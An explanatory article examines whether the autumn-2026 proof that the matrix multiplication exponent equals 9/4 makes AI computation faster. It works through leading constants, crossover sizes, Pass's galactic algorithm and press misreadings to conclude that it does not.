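# Does the 9/4 matrix multiplication result make AI computation faster?

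## What was proved in autumn 2026, and what was said about faster AI

Matrix multiplication combines two tables of numbers into a third. In autumn 2026, OpenAI models proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which describes how fast the work grows with the size of the tables, is exactly 9/4. The result does not make AI computation faster, even though most of the arithmetic in AI consists of matrix products. The theorem describes how the number of operations grows as matrices grow without limit, and nobody has shown that the algorithms behind it save any work on matrices of the sizes that AI models use.

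### Counting the cost of a matrix product

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. Multiplying two of them means pairing each row of the first with each column of the second, multiplying the paired entries and adding the results. If the first matrix has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and the second has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), the top left entry of the product is 1×5 + 2×7 = 19. The other three entries are found the same way, giving a product with rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). This takes eight multiplications and four additions. Pietraho (2022), in *Fast matrix multiplication*, writes out the same product with letters and expresses the eight as 2³. In general, multiplying two n×n matrices this way takes n³ multiplications.

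The schoolbook method of multiplying two n × n matrices computes n² entries, each with n multiplications and n − 1 additions. The total is 2n³ − n² operations, which is 12 for n = 2 and 1,999,000,000 for n = 1,000. For large matrices the n² term hardly matters, so the total is usually given as 2n³.

The schoolbook method needs about 2n³ operations. The n³ is the growth rate, so doubling n multiplies the work by eight. The 2 is the leading constant, which in practice can matter as much as the growth rate. For example, a hypothetical algorithm that needs 100 × n^2.25 operations would need about 3.2 million at n = 100, compared with 2 million for the schoolbook method. At n = 1,000, it would need about 562 million, compared with 2 billion. An algorithm with a lower growth rate always needs fewer operations once n is large enough, but a large constant can push that point beyond any matrix that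 fits in a computer.

The matrix multiplication exponent, written ω (omega), is the smallest power p such that some method multiplies two n-by-n matrices in about n^p arithmetic operations as n grows without limit. An exponent of 9/4 means that for every power p above 2.25, such as 2.2501, some algorithm uses at most C × n^p operations for some fixed number C, and that for powers below 2.25 no algorithm does. C may be different for each power, and it may be enormous, but the exponent doesn't indicate its size.

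Mathematicians narrow down ω by proving upper and lower bounds. An upper bound comes from an algorithm, or from a proof that one exists. A lower bound has to hold for every possible algorithm, including undiscovered ones, and is usually far harder to prove. Two bounds are easy. As the computer scientists Alman and Vassilevska Williams point out, the schoolbook method shows that ω is at most 3, and ω must be at least 2 because any algorithm has to write out n² entries.

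These counts use an idealized model, the arithmetic circuit, which is a list of exact additions, subtractions and multiplications, each counted as one unit. The model leaves out the time real chips take to fetch numbers from memory and the rounding in their arithmetic.

### Where matrix products come into AI

Each layer of a neural network stores its learned numbers, called weights, in matrices. To compute a layer's output, a program multiplies a weight matrix by the layer's input. It usually handles many inputs at once, placed side by side as the columns of a second matrix, so this step is a product of two matrices. Training sets the weights by running the network on a very large number of examples and adjusting the weights a little after each batch. Inference means using the finished model, for instance to answer a question. Both normally run on GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that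 do many arithmetic operations in parallel. A program that runs one operation on a GPU, such as a matrix product, is called a kernel.

If kernels needed far fewer operations, the savings would be worth a great deal of money. This is why people ask what a result in pure complexity theory means for AI.

### From 3 to 9/4

In 1969 the German mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applied repeatedly to blocks within a large n-by-n matrix, his method reduces the growth in the number of operations to about n^2.807. According to *OpenAI宣稱解開半世紀數學難題！矩陣乘法指數確定為2.25* (2026), in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 (the Liberty Times), Arnold Schönhage lowered the exponent to 2.522 in 1981, Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd lowered it to about 2.376 in 1990, and it fell by less than 0.005 over the next 36 years. In one of those later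 steps, Alman and Vassilevska Williams lowered the bound from 2.37287 to 2.37286. In August 2026 a team reached 2.371177 using methods that included AlphaEvolve, Google's AI tool for developing algorithms.

OpenAI's models then lowered the upper bound on ω using a different approach. A manuscript dated 24 September 2026 proved that ω is below 2.258, and another, dated 2 October, lowered the upper bound to 9/4, both over the complex numbers. The records since 1990 had come from increasingly refined analysis of an identity due to Coppersmith and Winograd. OpenAI's proofs start instead from identities for multiplying polynomials, as Rafael Pass explains in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026).

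The October proof established that algorithms with the right growth rate exist, but it did not construct one. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of the mathematics that OpenAI released that month, calls the argument non-constructive and notes that it gives "no competitive finite matrix size". Human mathematicians soon gave explicit algorithms, which a programmer could in principle write down. Pass gave one that uses only integer arithmetic, and Shpilka (2026) published another version on 27 October in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. An explicit algorithm can still have large constants.

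On 9 November, Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026) extended the upper bound to every field in an exposition titled *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*. A field is a number system with the four basic operations, such as the real numbers, the complex numbers, or whole numbers modulo a prime. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, a paper from October 2026, shows that no combination of the method's ingredients can yield a bound below 9/4, though a different method might.

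In a 111-page manuscript dated 24 November, OpenAI's model proved that no matrix multiplication algorithm has an exponent below 9/4, over any field. The proof is by contradiction. If such an algorithm existed, using it repeatedly would compress a network of small tensors (tables of numbers with several indices) that tests whether all the entries in a list are different. The compressed network would then need fewer resources than a separate theorem shows such networks require.

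| Date | Result | Bound on ω | Growth in work when n doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| before 1969 | Schoolbook method | at most 3 | 8 times |
| 1969 | Strassen | at most 2.807 | 7 times |
| 1990 | Coppersmith and Winograd | at most 2.376 | 5.19 times |
| August 2026 | Last record before OpenAI's | below 2.371177 | 5.17 times |
| 24 September 2026 | OpenAI | below 2.258 | 4.78 times |
| 2 October 2026 | OpenAI | at most 2.25 | 4.76 times |
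| 24 November 2026 | OpenAI | at least 2.25 | no algorithm sustains less than 4.76 times |

The November manuscript also gives a lower bound for each matrix size. For every n ≥ 2, a circuit that multiplies two n × n matrices needs at least n^2.25 / 2 multiplications or divisions, rounded up to a whole number, not counting additions and multiplications by fixed constants. The bound is about 2.8 million at n = 1,000, where the schoolbook method uses a billion multiplications, and 3 at n = 2, where Strassen's method uses seven.

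Maier (2026), in his newsletter article *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, mentions an older lower bound by Markus Bläser of about 2.5n² multiplications. Bläser's bound is stronger until n reaches about 625, because n^0.25 has to exceed 5 before the new bound overtakes it. At n = 1,000, Bläser's bound is 2.5 million multiplications and the new one is 2.8 million. The new bound is a major advance in theory because its lead grows without limit as n increases, but the difference is barely noticeable for matrices of ordinary size.

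OpenAI published a version of the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each logical step. As Maier describes it, the Lean version defines programs that use constants, inputs, addition, subtraction and multiplication, counts each operation as one unit, and requires every output to equal the corresponding entry of the matrix product exactly. The theorem in Lean is that the exponent for such programs equals 9/4 over every field, and companion statements cover rectangular matrices. The Lean version does not cover division or the bound of n^2.25 / 2 for each size, which the manuscript proves for circuits that may also divide. Leaving out division makes little difference to the exponent, because Strassen showed in 1973 that over infinite fields one can remove divisions from an algorithm without changing the exponent.

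The theorem holds for every exact method in every field, but it has no bearing on how long any of these methods takes on a chip.

### Reactions in November 2026

Specialists discussed what the result meant for theory. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, a post on his theoretical computer science blog, described two shocks. One was that the value of ω is now known and is a rational number. The bigger one was that an AI could prove that ω is greater than 2, a task he had not expected to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, the most famous conjecture in his field. Many of his colleagues had been confident that ω was 2.

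The emphasis on social media was similar. The Swedish news site Techkoll's *OpenAI hävdar i ny preprint att matrismultiplikationens exponent är exakt 9/4* (2026) relayed a post on X by a user named Deedy, who thought the problem might rank second only to P = NP in the study of algorithms. It also reported that the discussion site Hacker News titled its thread "Matrix Multiplication is Θ(n^2.25)". As Techkoll relays them, neither contains a promise of faster AI. The thread's title slightly overstates the mathematics. Θ would mean that a single algorithm achieves n^2.25 up to a constant factor, whereas an exponent of 9/4 guarantees only that algorithms can come arbitrarily close to that rate.

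The general press did mention AI, mostly to lower expectations. Antipov (2026), in *Быстрее уже невозможно* ("Faster is no longer possible") on the Russian site SecurityLab, comes closest to suggesting a speedup. He calls the result especially interesting for the AI industry because computers constantly multiply huge arrays of numbers to train and run neural networks. In the same paragraph, he adds that the proof by itself will neither speed up existing processors nor cut the cost of training, since real performance depends on chip design, memory access and how programmers implement the algorithm.

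自由時報 was more guarded, telling readers not to expect an immediate gain of the same size in training speed or GPU performance, which leaves room for a smaller or later gain. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix) explained in *矩阵乘法难题被AI破解？* (2026) that the count of n^2.25 / 2 multiplications belongs to a theoretical model, is not the running time of a real chip, and will not directly make existing GPUs faster. Maier was the most direct, saying the result "would not change practical computing".

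None of these writers claimed that the theorem speeds up AI, and Antipov, 自由時報 and 凤凰网 don't attribute that claim to OpenAI either. But a reader who learns from the coverage that AI runs on matrix multiplication, and that AI has just settled how fast matrix multiplication can be, can infer that the theorem makes AI faster.

The November half of the result is a lower bound, which rules out algorithms but provides none, so it cannot make any program faster. If either half could help AI, it would be the upper bound from October, which the headlines of late November treated as old news. Antipov's headline may lead readers to the opposite error, that computers have reached their limit. At n = 1,000, the schoolbook method uses more than 350 times as many multiplications as the lower bound requires, so the theorem leaves plenty of room for improvement at that size, though nobody may ever find a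 way to use it.

The denials need checking too. Antipov, 自由時報 and 凤凰网 give sensible reasons in a sentence or two, but they do not calculate any speeds. Someone deciding whether to put engineers on the problem would find it hard to act on "not directly" or "not immediately".

### The same story in 2024

A much smaller advance had led to much bolder headlines two and a half years earlier. Quanta Magazine's *New breakthrough brings matrix multiplication closer to ideal* (2024) reported that Ran Duan, Renfei Zhou and Hongxun Wu had found a new technique for lowering the exponent, and described the numerical improvement as relatively small. Ars Technica covered the work in March 2024, and its headline survives in reposts such as Lifeboat's *Matrix multiplication breakthrough could lead to faster, more efficient AI models* (2024). Ars Technica did suggest that the result could make AI faster, on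 the grounds that fewer computational steps could speed up training.

A longer repost, Kowatek's *Matrix multiplication breakthrough could lead to faster, more efficient AI models*, gives the total improvement over the 2020 record as 0.0013076. If the old and new algorithms had the same leading constant, which is a generous assumption, this reduction in the exponent would mean 1.2 percent fewer operations for matrices with 10,000 rows and columns. That saving is relative to the previous record holder, an algorithm that AI software did not use.

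OpenAI's improvement from 2.371177 to 2.25 is more than ninety times as large as the 2024 improvement. At n = 10,000, the same generous calculation, which assumes equal constants, reduces the number of operations to a third, compared with 99 percent for the 2024 result. A claim about faster AI therefore has more support in 2026 than it had in 2024 and deserves a proper answer, although the assumption of equal constants is no safer now.

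Judging such a claim requires checking what the exponent implies for a matrix of a given size, how large the constants are, and how fast GPUs already multiply matrices. It also depends on whether Strassen-style methods beat that speed and stay accurate, and on how much any gain would shorten training runs or the time users wait for a reply.

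## Working out what the exponent means for a matrix of a given size

The simplest way to estimate a speed-up from the theorem is to divide the growth rate n³ by n^2.25, which leaves n^0.75. For n = 16,384, a side length that occurs in the weight matrices of large language models, this is about 1,448. If that ratio were the actual speed-up, a computer that now spends a year multiplying such matrices could finish in about six hours.

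The same division already gave a large number in 1990, long before OpenAI's proof. Coppersmith and Winograd's exponent of 2.376 leaves n^0.624, which is about 426 at n = 16,384, but nobody has multiplied matrices 426 times faster because of it. Quanta Magazine (2022) described the algorithms with record exponents as "of purely theoretical interest", since they beat methods like Strassen's only at extremely large sizes. The record of August 2026 raises the number from 426 to 447. Lowering the exponent from that record to 2.25 gives a further factor of about 3.2 at this size, if the old and new algorithms have equal leading constants.

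### Putting the constants back

Dividing growth rates treats every leading constant as 1. The schoolbook method actually costs about 2n³ operations. Suppose that an algorithm with exponent 9/4 costs C × n^2.25. The two costs are equal when

2n³ = C × n^2.25.

Dividing both sides by n^2.25 gives 2n^0.75 = C, and solving for n gives

n = (C/2)^(4/3).

This is the crossover size. The schoolbook method needs fewer operations below it, and the 9/4 algorithm needs fewer above it.

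| Leading constant C | Crossover size | Storage for one matrix of that size, at 2 bytes per entry | Operations at n = 16,384, against the schoolbook method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 184 | 68 kilobytes | 29 times fewer |
| 1,000 | about 3,970 | 31 megabytes | 2.9 times fewer |
| 10,000 | about 85,500 | 15 gigabytes | 3.5 times more |
| 1 million | about 40 million | 3,100 terabytes | 345 times more |
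| 1 billion | about 400 billion | 315 billion terabytes | 345,000 times more |

If the constant C is ten times as large, the crossover size is 21.5 times as large. The largest C that still breaks even at a given size n is 2n^0.75, which is about 2,900 at n = 16,384. To halve the number of operations at that size, C would have to be about 1,450 or less.

The schoolbook method is also the easiest one to beat. Strassen's original method, carried down to single numbers, takes about 7n^2.807 operations, including additions. A 9/4 algorithm with C = 1 million would not match that count until n reached about 1.8 billion, compared with 40 million for the schoolbook method.

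The n in these formulas is the side of a square matrix, but many multiplications in AI involve matrices that are not square. Suppose a program multiplies a 16,384-by-16,384 weight matrix by an input with only 128 columns. The simplest way to use a square algorithm is to cut both matrices into 128-by-128 blocks, so n is 128. Even the naive reading then gives a speedup of only 38 times, and the largest constant at which the algorithm breaks even falls from 2,900 to 76.

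The known algorithms only approach 9/4, so any actual algorithm would have an exponent slightly above it. For an algorithm with exponent p, the crossover size is (C/2)^(1/(3 − p)). With C = 1 million, an exponent of 2.26 would raise the crossover size only from 40 million to about 50 million, but an algorithm closer to 9/4 can have a far larger C. Anyone who claims a speed-up therefore has to name a particular algorithm, with its own exponent and constant.

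In *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, Pass calls his explicit algorithm "galactic", the usual word for an algorithm that becomes faster than the alternatives only on inputs too large to occur in practice. He describes the hidden constants as "enormous".

### The lower bound at practical sizes

OpenAI's lower bound of n^2.25 / 2 multiplications or divisions includes the constant factor, 1/2, so it gives a number for every matrix size without further assumptions.

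| n | Lower bound | Schoolbook multiplications | Schoolbook divided by bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 6 | 27 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 15,812 | 1 million | 63 |
| 4,096 | 67 million | 69 billion | 1,024 |
| 16,384 | 1.5 billion | 4.4 trillion | about 2,900 |

At n = 16,384, the lower bound is fewer than six multiplications per entry of the product, while the schoolbook method uses 16,384. An algorithm that used a hundredth of the schoolbook multiplications would still use 29 times the bound. Some of that gap may be impossible to close, because a lower bound can be far below what any algorithm can achieve.

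For small matrices, the bound is well below the true minimum. Rybin (2025), in *Using GPT-5 to prove new theorems on matrix multiplication*, notes that the bound for 2-by-2 matrices is 3 multiplications, while the true minimum is 7. Strassen's 1969 method uses 7, so it is the best possible at that size. For 3-by-3 matrices, the bound is 6. *A Lower Bound of 21 for 3×3 Matrix Multiplication over 𝔽₂* (2026) puts the minimum at 21 or more in arithmetic with only the numbers 0 and 1, and Sun (2026), in *An Exact 56-Addition, Rank-23 Scheme for General 3×3 Matrix Multiplication*, gives a method that uses 23.

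Sun's method also shows why it matters which operations a theorem counts. For plain numbers, it takes more work than the schoolbook method even though it uses fewer multiplications. It uses 23 multiplications and 56 additions or subtractions, a total of 79 operations, while the schoolbook method uses 27 multiplications and 18 additions, a total of 45.

The recipe saves work when the nine entries are themselves large blocks. With blocks of 1,000 by 1,000, one multiplication takes about 2 billion operations and one addition takes a million. Avoiding four multiplications therefore saves about 8 billion operations, while the 38 extra additions take 38 million. For this reason, researchers looking for small recipes of this kind concentrate on the multiplications.

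### From operations to running time

The time a chip needs depends on both the number of operations and how fast the chip performs them, and that speed differs between algorithms.

Suppose a chip can perform at most 10^15 operations a second. The schoolbook method at n = 16,384 needs 8.8 × 10^12 operations, which take 8.8 milliseconds at full rate. An algorithm that needs half as many operations, but runs at a third of the full rate because the chip has to wait for numbers to arrive from memory, would take 13.2 milliseconds, which is 50% longer. This cannot happen in the circuit model, because it does not count the time spent moving numbers.

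The operation count also doesn't reflect the order in which the operations must be done. A thousand additions count as 1,000 operations whether they are independent or each needs the result of the one before. A chip that can do a thousand additions at once finishes the independent ones in a single step but needs a thousand steps for the dependent ones.

The model also doesn't account for the length of numbers. Pass's algorithm works with integers, and its formula counts a multiplication as one unit of work whether the integers have three digits or three thousand. AI chips do most of their work on numbers of 16 bits or fewer and round every result that does not fit. With three significant digits, for example, 1,000 + 1.23 rounds to 1,000, and subtracting 1,000 then leaves 0 instead of 1.23. Algorithms that save multiplications add entries together first and separate the results afterwards,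 which can cause this kind of loss.

All of this limits what the upper and lower bounds imply about running time. The lower bound still allows faster computation, since a chip that does twice as many operations per second halves the running time without contradicting the theorem.

### What the theorem rules out, and what it leaves open

The lower bound applies only to methods that compute the exact product of any two matrices. It doesn't cover many useful products, such as those from methods that return a nearly correct answer.

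The bound also does not apply to methods that work only for special matrices. Suppose each row of the first matrix has only five nonzero entries. If we skip the zeros, the schoolbook method needs 5n² multiplications, or 1.3 billion at n = 16,384, which is below the bound of 1.5 billion. If the first matrix has nonzero entries only on its diagonal, n² multiplications are enough, about 270 million.

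The theorem treats both matrices as unknown inputs, but when a company runs a finished AI model, one of the two is a weight matrix whose numbers no longer change. OpenAI's bound for each size does not count multiplications by fixed numbers, so it gives no minimum for a product with a fixed weight matrix. The theorem also leaves open whether someone could prepare a weight matrix once, with some extra computation, and then compute all later products with it using far fewer operations.

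The theorem does rule out a general exact algorithm whose number of steps grows more slowly than n^2.25. It therefore rules out the field's great hope, "exponent two", which Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) explained as multiplying two matrices in only n² steps. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) reports that an independent rebuild of the Lean proof passed two separate checking programs.

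Ruling out an exponent of 2 is a large loss for theorists. As Maier points out, many algorithms for graphs and linear algebra have running times that depend on ω, and those formulas now have a definite value. The loss is modest at practical matrix sizes, because the ratio of n^2.25 to n² is n^0.25, which is about 11 at n = 16,384 and 32 at n = 1 million. An algorithm with exponent 2 would also have needed a small constant to be usable, and nobody had such an algorithm.

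### How misreadings show up in news reports

The most common mistake is to treat the exponent as giving an exact number of operations. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Claims It Has Proved the Exact Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, gives the answer as "exactly n^2.25", but later correctly explains that the exponent describes how the number of operations grows with the size of the matrix.

In an article on the earlier records, the science news site IFLScience wrote that an exponent below 2.4 means "fewer than 64,000 calculations" for two 100-by-100 matrices. That figure comes from 100^2.4, which is about 63,000, with the constant factor set to 1, but the exponent alone can't give an operation count for a particular n. The schoolbook method needs 1,990,000 operations at that size, so a reader will infer a thirtyfold saving that the exponent does not support.

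The same article reports that most experts expected 10,000 steps to be enough for 100-by-100 matrices. An exponent of 2 would not have implied that, because the number of steps also depends on the constant that multiplies n². At this size, OpenAI's lower bound is 15,812 multiplications and Bläser's older one is about 25,000, so 10,000 was too few even while most researchers believed that ω was 2.

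Another mistake is to promise a gain at every size. The 2024 Ars Technica article that Kowatek reposted described the aim of lowering ω as "a broad efficiency gain across all sizes of matrices". A lower exponent guarantees a gain only above the crossover size. With C = 1 million, every matrix with fewer than 40 million rows is below that size.

How much a lower exponent changes the work depends on the matrix size and the constant factors. The exponent fell by about 5 percent between August and October 2026, but that does not mean 5 percent less work. If the constants are equal, the work falls by a factor of 1.7 at n = 100 and by a factor of 3.2 at n = 16,384. If they are unequal, the work may rise.

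*Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), a post on the long-running theory blog Computational Complexity, states the 9/4 result over any field and "when computed by an arithmetic circuit". Reports that call 9/4 a limit usually leave out these conditions, so readers may think that chips, or approximate and sparse methods, have reached a limit.

The mistake that matters most for AI is assuming that fewer operations means less time. Reports often make it within one sentence, going from fewer steps to faster training. A report that avoids it will mention something besides the operation count. 自由時報, for instance, told its readers that real efficiency still depends on the size of the matrices, how programmers implement the algorithm and the hardware.

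## Estimating how large a matrix the 9/4 algorithm needs

*Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, by Rafael Pass, gives no matrix size, but the formulas for its explicit algorithm are definite enough to calculate one. To get an exponent even slightly below Strassen's 2.807, the algorithm has to cut a matrix into more than 10^220 rows and columns of blocks, or about 10^7,560 if one follows the proof to the end. Exponents near 9/4 need far more. Weight matrices in current language models mostly have a few thousand to a few tens of thousands of rows.

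### Galactic algorithms

Pass calls his algorithm "galactic", a word Lipton (2010) introduced in his blog post *Galactic Algorithms*. Lipton had the idea, and his colleague Ken Regan thought of the name. One of Lipton's examples is a family of graph algorithms that follow from a theorem of Neil Robertson and Paul Seymour. Their running time grows slowly, but the constants are very large. The computer scientist David Johnson joked that for any graph that fits into the known universe, he would prefer a running time of n^70 to a constant time with one of these algorithms' constants.

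Lipton also listed the matrix multiplication algorithms of Strassen and of Coppersmith and Winograd. Michael Mitzenmacher objected to including Strassen's, which he assigns as a programming exercise, because his students' versions become faster than the ordinary method once matrices have a few dozen rows. Other readers pointed out that the students were comparing their versions with simple, slow code. Regan answered that he and Lipton could have used Coppersmith and Winograd's algorithm as the example instead.

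Lipton did not mean "galactic" as an insult. A galactic algorithm may contain a technique that later works in a usable one, or refute a conjecture about what is impossible. Researchers sometimes reduce the constants too.

### The older example: Coppersmith and Winograd

Every record from 1990 to August 2026 relied on the identities of Coppersmith and Winograd. Li (2026), in *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent*, cites a proof by Ambainis, Filmus and Le Gall that even a broad generalization of the method, applied to those identities, cannot give an exponent below 2.3078.

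*Improving the Leading Constant of Matrix Multiplication* (Alman and Yu, 2024) calculates how large the matrices have to be. The calculation concerns the base identity, a fixed recipe that multiplies v-by-v block matrices using r block products, where r is less than v³. Strassen's identity has v = 2 and r = 7. A program applies the recipe to large blocks, then to smaller blocks inside each block product, and so on. The resulting exponent is the logarithm of r to base v.

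Alman and Yu used a simple version of the Coppersmith-Winograd method, whose exponent approaches 2.404 as the number of blocks grows. Their assumptions favor the method, so the matrix sizes actually needed are larger than their estimates.

| Side of the base identity | Exponent |
|---|---|
| 8^100, about 10^90 | 2.956 |
| 8^10,000, about 10^9,031 | 2.562 |
| 8^62,500, about 10^56,443 | 2.500 |
| 8^1,000,000, about 10^903,090 | 2.450 |

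The 9/4 algorithm is still worse than Strassen's for a matrix with 10^90 rows and columns. A matrix with one entry for each of the about 10^80 atoms in the visible universe would have only 10^40 rows and columns.

The method needs very large matrices partly because it relies on a tool from number theory, large sets of whole numbers in which no three are evenly spaced. These sets become dense enough to help only at enormous sizes. Alman and Yu expect that a practical algorithm would have to avoid them. Pass's construction avoids them but becomes large for other reasons.

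### How Pass's algorithm works

Pass turns matrix multiplication into polynomial multiplication, which takes few multiplications. A polynomial is a list of coefficients, so the list (1, 2) stands for 1 + 2z. Multiplying a polynomial with a coefficients by one with b coefficients takes a × b multiplications by the usual method, but a + b − 1 are enough. A program evaluates both polynomials at a + b − 1 points, multiplies the two values at each point and uses the results to calculate the coefficients of the product. For two polynomials with 100 coefficients each, this takes 199 multiplications instead of 10,000.

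The coefficients may themselves be matrices. A polynomial with a single coefficient is then a matrix, and multiplying two such polynomials is ordinary matrix multiplication. Pass starts from that case and repeatedly exchanges large matrices for longer polynomials with smaller matrices as coefficients, until the method that needs fewer operations can handle most of the computation.

**The telescoping sum.** Suppose that we want to multiply one polynomial A by each of four others, P₁ to P₄. Pass combines the four into three, P₁ − zP₂, P₂ − zP₃ and P₃ − zP₄, and multiplies each by A. He then shifts the three results by 0, 1 and 2 places and adds them:

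A(P₁ − zP₂) + zA(P₂ − zP₃) + z²A(P₃ − zP₄) = AP₁ − z³AP₄.

The middle terms cancel. If AP₁ has at most three coefficients, it fits in the first three places and does not overlap with z³AP₄, so we can read AP₁ directly. Subtracting AP₁ from the first result leaves −zAP₂, which gives AP₂, and we get the other products in the same way. Three multiplications produce four products, and in general c multiplications produce c + 1.

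This alone saves nothing, because each combined polynomial is one coefficient longer than the originals. But if c is large enough, the sum has a gap between its two remaining terms, and Pass uses it for one more product. He multiplies the coefficients of another polynomial Q by a symbol ε, which behaves like a tiny number, and spreads them over the ends of the combined polynomials. Some coefficients of εAQ land in the gap, and dividing them by ε gives the matching coefficients of AQ. Elsewhere Q causes only errors proportional to ε, which a standard technique removes at the end. So c multiplications yield c + 2 products, though only the middle coefficients of AQ are obtained. With c = 4, four multiplications yield six products, counting AQ.

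When a polynomial has several variables, the trick works in each one separately. With two variables and c = 4, 16 multiplications yield a 6-by-6 table of 36 products. With 2d variables, c^(2d) multiplications yield (c + 2)^(2d) products. Pass calls the number of multiplications u.

He cannot use all the products, because the next round needs inputs of the same type as this one. He keeps those with complete results in d of the variables and middle coefficients in the other d. In the two-variable example, 26 of the 36 qualify. In general he keeps at least one in d + 1, which is w = (c + 2)^(2d)/(d + 1) products.

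All of these products still share the same left factor, A. Pass removes that restriction with another round of interpolation, which less than doubles the number of multiplications. He can then replace matrices with w columns by matrices with u columns.

Matrix multiplication has three dimensions: the rows of the first matrix, the columns of the second, and the side they share. A recipe that saves columns can also save rows, because transposing a product swaps its two factors. Exchanging a factor with the output in a similar way saves on the shared side. Pass combines all three versions, so every dimension shrinks by w/u while the number of products rises by a factor of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8.

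He does this twice per round, to lengthen both polynomials equally. Each round divides the side of the matrices by Λ = (w/u)², with w/u rounded down, and multiplies the number of products by 8 × 8 = 64. The polynomials become longer by a factor of about ρ = 1 + 3/(c − 1) in each of 6d variables, so the final evaluation takes ρ^(6d) times as much work.

After k rounds, Pass evaluates the remaining polynomials, which gives a base identity with side v = w² × Λ^k. He applies this identity as Strassen did, first to blocks, then to the blocks within them, down to single numbers.

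Each round allows a matrix side Λ times as large and costs 64ρ^(6d) times as many multiplications. An algorithm with exponent τ would need Λ^τ times as many for the same increase. The recipe therefore achieves an exponent below τ, given enough rounds, if

64 × ρ^(6d) < Λ^τ.

### Putting numbers into the formulas

Pass does not do the following calculation, but it uses only his formulas. The exponent to beat is τ = 2.80735, from Strassen's 1969 algorithm.

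With c = 4, ρ is 1 + 3/3 = 2. The ratio w/u is 36^d/(16^d(d + 1)) = 2.25^d/(d + 1). The smallest d that meets the condition is 72.

| Quantity | d = 71 | d = 72 |
|---|---|---|
| w/u = 2.25^d/(d + 1) | 1.40 × 10^23 | 3.12 × 10^23 |
| Λ = (w/u)² | 1.97 × 10^46 | 9.72 × 10^46 |
| Cost of a round, 64 × 2^(6d) | 11.1 × 10^129 | 7.1 × 10^131 |
| Strassen's cost, Λ^2.80735 | 9.3 × 10^129 | 8.1 × 10^131 |
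| Condition met | no | yes |

For d = 72, w is (36^72)/73, or about 1.55 × 10^110, and w² is about 2.4 × 10^220, the smallest value for any choice of c. Since v is w² multiplied by Λ at least once, the base identity has a side of more than 10^220.

A weight matrix with 16,384 rows has a side of about 10^4. Even with a million rows, its side would be 10^214 times too small. A program could pad the matrix with zeros up to the required size, but nearly all of its operations would then involve zeros.

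The figure of 10^220 is also too low, because it leaves out the rounds. With c = 4 and d = 72, the work per round is 7.1, compared with 8.1 for Strassen's method, so each round gains a factor of only 1.15. Before the first round, the recipe needs about 10^503 times as much work as Strassen's method, because Pass's bound on the number of multiplications includes large fixed factors. Making up that difference takes about 8,400 rounds, and v grows to about 10^395,000. Larger values of d gain more per round and so need fewer rounds. The smallest side found in a search over c and d is about 10^7,560, for c = 6, d = 135 and 112 rounds. Removing ε makes it even larger.

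Even beating the schoolbook method would require an impractically large matrix. With c = 4 and d = 70, getting an exponent just below 3 takes 53 rounds and a matrix with a side length of about 10^2,630.

### Why exponents closer to 9/4 need larger matrices

For a fixed c, the exponent of Pass's recipe cannot go below a limit, however large d becomes:

(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c).

The limit is 2.564 for c = 4, 2.367 for c = 10 and 2.261 for c = 100. For very large c, the two logarithms are close to 3/c and 2/c, so their ratio tends to 3/2 and the limit tends to 3/2 × 3/2 = 9/4. Getting closer to 9/4 therefore requires a larger c.

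But a larger c weakens the basic trick. Each variable multiplies the number of products by 1.5 when c = 4, but by only 1.01 when c = 200. The recipe still has to make up for the factor of 64 in each round and for the products that Pass discards, so it needs many more variables.

| Exponent to beat | c | d | w², which v has to exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (schoolbook) | 4 | 37 | 10^112 |
| 2.807 (Strassen) | 4 | 72 | 10^220 |
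| 2.371177 (August 2026 record) | 17 | 1,650 | about 10^8,430 |
| 2.26 | 200 | 360,000 | about 10^3,320,000 |

The sizes in the last column again leave out the rounds. In Pass's family, even the algorithms with exponents near 2.8 are hopeless in practice, and those with exponents near 9/4 are much worse. It is therefore misleading to speak of "the 9/4 algorithm" as something a programmer might run on a matrix.

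These sizes apply to the algorithm as Pass wrote it. He was proving a bound on the exponent, which constant factors don't affect, so he accepted waste that an engineer would not. For example, his algorithm computes a batch of w³ matrix products and keeps only one. With c = 4 and d = 72, this wastes a factor of more than 10^330. A more careful version would need smaller matrices, and an entirely different algorithm might need far smaller ones. This calculation doesn't give a minimum size for either.

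### Whether the other proofs give smaller recipes

OpenAI's proof is non-constructive, so it gives no explicit algorithm from which to estimate a matrix size. Pass and Shpilka each have a constructive proof, but Doğan and colleagues give only the exponents for these and mention no matrix size.

Doğan and colleagues assign each polynomial product a value that measures how much matrix multiplication one can extract from it. They define this value as the best result over arbitrarily many copies of the product, which makes the proof short. But the bound then comes from a limit rather than a particular number of copies, so the proof does not directly give a matrix size.

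The barrier theorem in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* gives no size for a base identity either.

The same paper also proves that multiplying an n-by-√n matrix by a √n-by-n matrix takes about n² operations as n grows without limit. Previously, mathematicians could prove this growth rate only if the short side was at most about n^0.32. A language model performs products of this shape when it compares 16,384 tokens with one another using vectors of 128 numbers, because 128 is the square root of 16,384. But the schoolbook method needs only 2 × 128 × n² operations here. An algorithm with n² growth would need a leading constant below 256 to use fewer operations, and these proofs give no reason to expect a constant that small.

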